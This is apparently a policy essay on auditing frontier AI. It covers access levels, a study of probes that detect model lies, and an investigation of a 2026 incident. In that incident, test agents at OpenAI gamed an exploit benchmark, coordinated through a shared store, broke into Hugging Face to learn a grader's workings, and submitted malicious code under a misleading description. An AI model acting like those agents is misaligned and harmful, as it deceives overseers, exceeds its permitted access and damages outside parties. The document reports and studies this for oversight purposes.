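Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Other industries handle such risks with temporary accounts, escorts and on-site reading rooms, but AI companies may lack staff with the time or experience to run them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits might still outweigh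 the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak evidence, because a company that benefits from a few days of black-box testing may still be worse off if it gives evaluators deeper access.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far the public can rely on an audit's conclusions. At the first level, which matches the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI, and say the leading developers should soon reach the second, where auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and the fourth would presumably require much better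 evidence about hardware use than today's inspection methods provide.

The auditors in this scheme would see the company's compute allocation, models, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. They need such broad access because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases, or through poor security around a model that performs well in tests.

### What access is worth in data

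A developer may refuse to open its model but agree to answer more queries. Goyal and colleagues measured whether an auditor could make up for a lack of access with more data or compute. For each of three tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that acts as the auditor by taking in information from the model and giving a verdict. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it had and how many parameters it contained, then compared its performance across the combinations.

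| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do predictions differ, on average, between two groups? | Has the developer swapped in the response to another input? | Did the model lie when it replied? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Language models from Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion) |
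| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and a larger probe | Access, including the layer nearest the input | Access to one hidden layer, then data |

The fairness task uses a simple definition:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

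With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but seeing more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of seeing more of the model makes sense, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

For the other two tasks, the researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

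In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer replaces the model's real response to a query with its response to a similar input. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

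For the lie task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a user asked a model whether a statement was true. Separate instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and got the same statement right when not told to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

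| Average AUROC for detecting lies | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, and opening each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. But scores differed between models. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule that suits one model may be wrong for another.

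The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included a model denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intention, and a model changing its answer under pressure. On lies told under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive rather than of lying.

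A fall from 0.99 to 0.67 greatly reduces the share of lies an auditor can catch. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts flagging 5% of honest replies. She would catch about 90% of lies with an AUROC of 0.98, but only about 15% with 0.67. If only one reply in 1,000 were a lie, even the better detector would flag about 55 honest replies for every lie it caught.

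"Compute" in this study means the size of the probe, and Llama 3.1 405B has about two million times as many parameters as the largest probe. The results therefore do not show that auditors need little computing power. The study does not measure the computing power needed to run a large model millions of times, fine-tune it or let an agent work for days. Running 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each through a 70-billion-parameter model would take only about an hour and a half of GPU time, even at 4% of an H100's peak speed.

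The study also doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, because its probes could read activations but could not use gradients or fine-tune the model. Goyal and colleagues show that seeing more layers can bring quickly diminishing returns, at least for detecting familiar kinds of lies. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny models with five inputs each, so they are weaker evidence about frontier AI. For someone negotiating an audit, the most useful result may be that the right mix of access, data and compute depends on the question the audit is meant to answer.

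### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms on which they worked.

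The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. About 30–40% of the programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

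Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes. They did not simply submit them, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI had apparently not included that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from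 agents that had used the message board.

The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This makes their account of what the agents did there fairly strong.

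They could say much less about why it happened. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could repeat the test with different instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. The seven questions also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI reported that agents had compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered nothing after that date.

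OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. METR states that, except where the report says so, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also admits that the investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but the investigators stand by their conclusions.

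Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and was often too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and its analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

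The analysis used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or 4% of the American testing centre's annual budget. An auditor with her own computing power could have used a different model. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could process them all once in about 3,700 GPU hours at 40% of peak speed. A British researcher could get that many hours from a single Gateway award, although processing the transcripts repeatedly would take far more. OpenAI would still have had to let the transcripts leave its premises.

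According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had proposed broader access for such investigations, so that outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case, as METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

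In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about how valuable the investigation was. One argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI controlled the redactions and could refuse access next time. Another thought it was much better than a report from the company alone. Both points are reasonable, since there would have been no outside account without OpenAI's consent, and the company could decide which questions that account covered.

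### Why California's law did not apply

Although the attack targeted a real company, OpenAI had no duty to report it under California's SB 53. The law requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but according to KQED, only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Lawmakers had narrowed the duty before they passed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A narrower duty spares companies from reporting every odd test result, which is useful when a test is meant to provoke bad behaviour, but it makes little sense to exempt a test that has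 affected outsiders.

The law did not cover later disclosures either, according to Mission Local. These included intrusions by AI systems from Anthropic and Meta, and a May incident in which agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. SB 53 does not require outside audits, although Senator Scott Wiener's original bill did. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change.

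### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the findings

Some companies have started inviting outside assessors to stay longer. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's premises and systems, as METR's team did for six days. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. By October, Reuters was reporting a dispute over what such reviews would make public. Goyal and colleagues, who cite both, describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

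| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation | OpenAI agreed to admit METR, which took no fee but used free API credits | Messages, transcripts and staff, but not the main model | OpenAI received a private report, and the public a redacted one |
| Embedded evaluation | The developer and the evaluator agree to work together | The developer's premises and systems, as far as the agreement allows | In dispute in October 2026 |
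| California's SB 53 | Nobody, because the law requires no outside auditor | Nothing | The state gets the company's own confidential summaries of internal risks |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Developers hire accredited auditors on standard terms, with other ways of paying them to be explored | Models, training, compute allocation, governance records and staff | The public gets a summary, the company's board the full report, and regulators sometimes the full report too |

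In September 2026, leading companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on external audits, which may lead to more such arrangements. But a voluntary commitment gives auditors no legal right to enter, so those who ask awkward questions may still depend on the company's goodwill.

Payment can create a similar problem, because an auditor whose income comes from the companies it audits has a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also want a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed American companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

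Refusing a fee does not make an auditor fully independent. METR refused one but still needed OpenAI's permission, data and computing credits, and its future work depends on good relations with developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that private companies largely manage the data and computing power that outside audits need. Public money could pay for the computing power, but the data and the model have to come from the developer, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

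A legal right of access would let an auditor criticize a company without losing access to it. It would also give the government a role in choosing the auditors or their questions, which some people fear would lead to political interference. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by guaranteeing access by law and letting an accredited private auditor decide what to examine. The company would then have less influence over the audit's scope, and officials would not need to run the audit themselves.

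### Congress after the November elections

The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a federal framework for some of this. It includes reporting duties, and Goyal and colleagues cite it as a federal bill that also proposes audit requirements. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

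Trahan was objecting to the Trump administration's plan to vet models under rules it had not published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime". Secret vetting might give officials deep access to a model, but the public could not judge whether they used that access well or favoured some companies over others.

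The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law without making one likely. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that Congress would struggle to override a veto of a strong one. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

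Smaller measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin sees signs that two-thirds of each chamber might support whistleblower protections and a duty to report incidents to Congress. The reporting duty would repeat California's mistake if it excluded attacks that begin during a safety test. Congress could also fund the American testing centre through a spending or defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

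Committees can hold hearings without the president's agreement. Wiblin suggests making company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. An auditor could use those answers to decide which records to ask for, and a false answer would carry a legal risk that a false voluntary disclosure usually does not.
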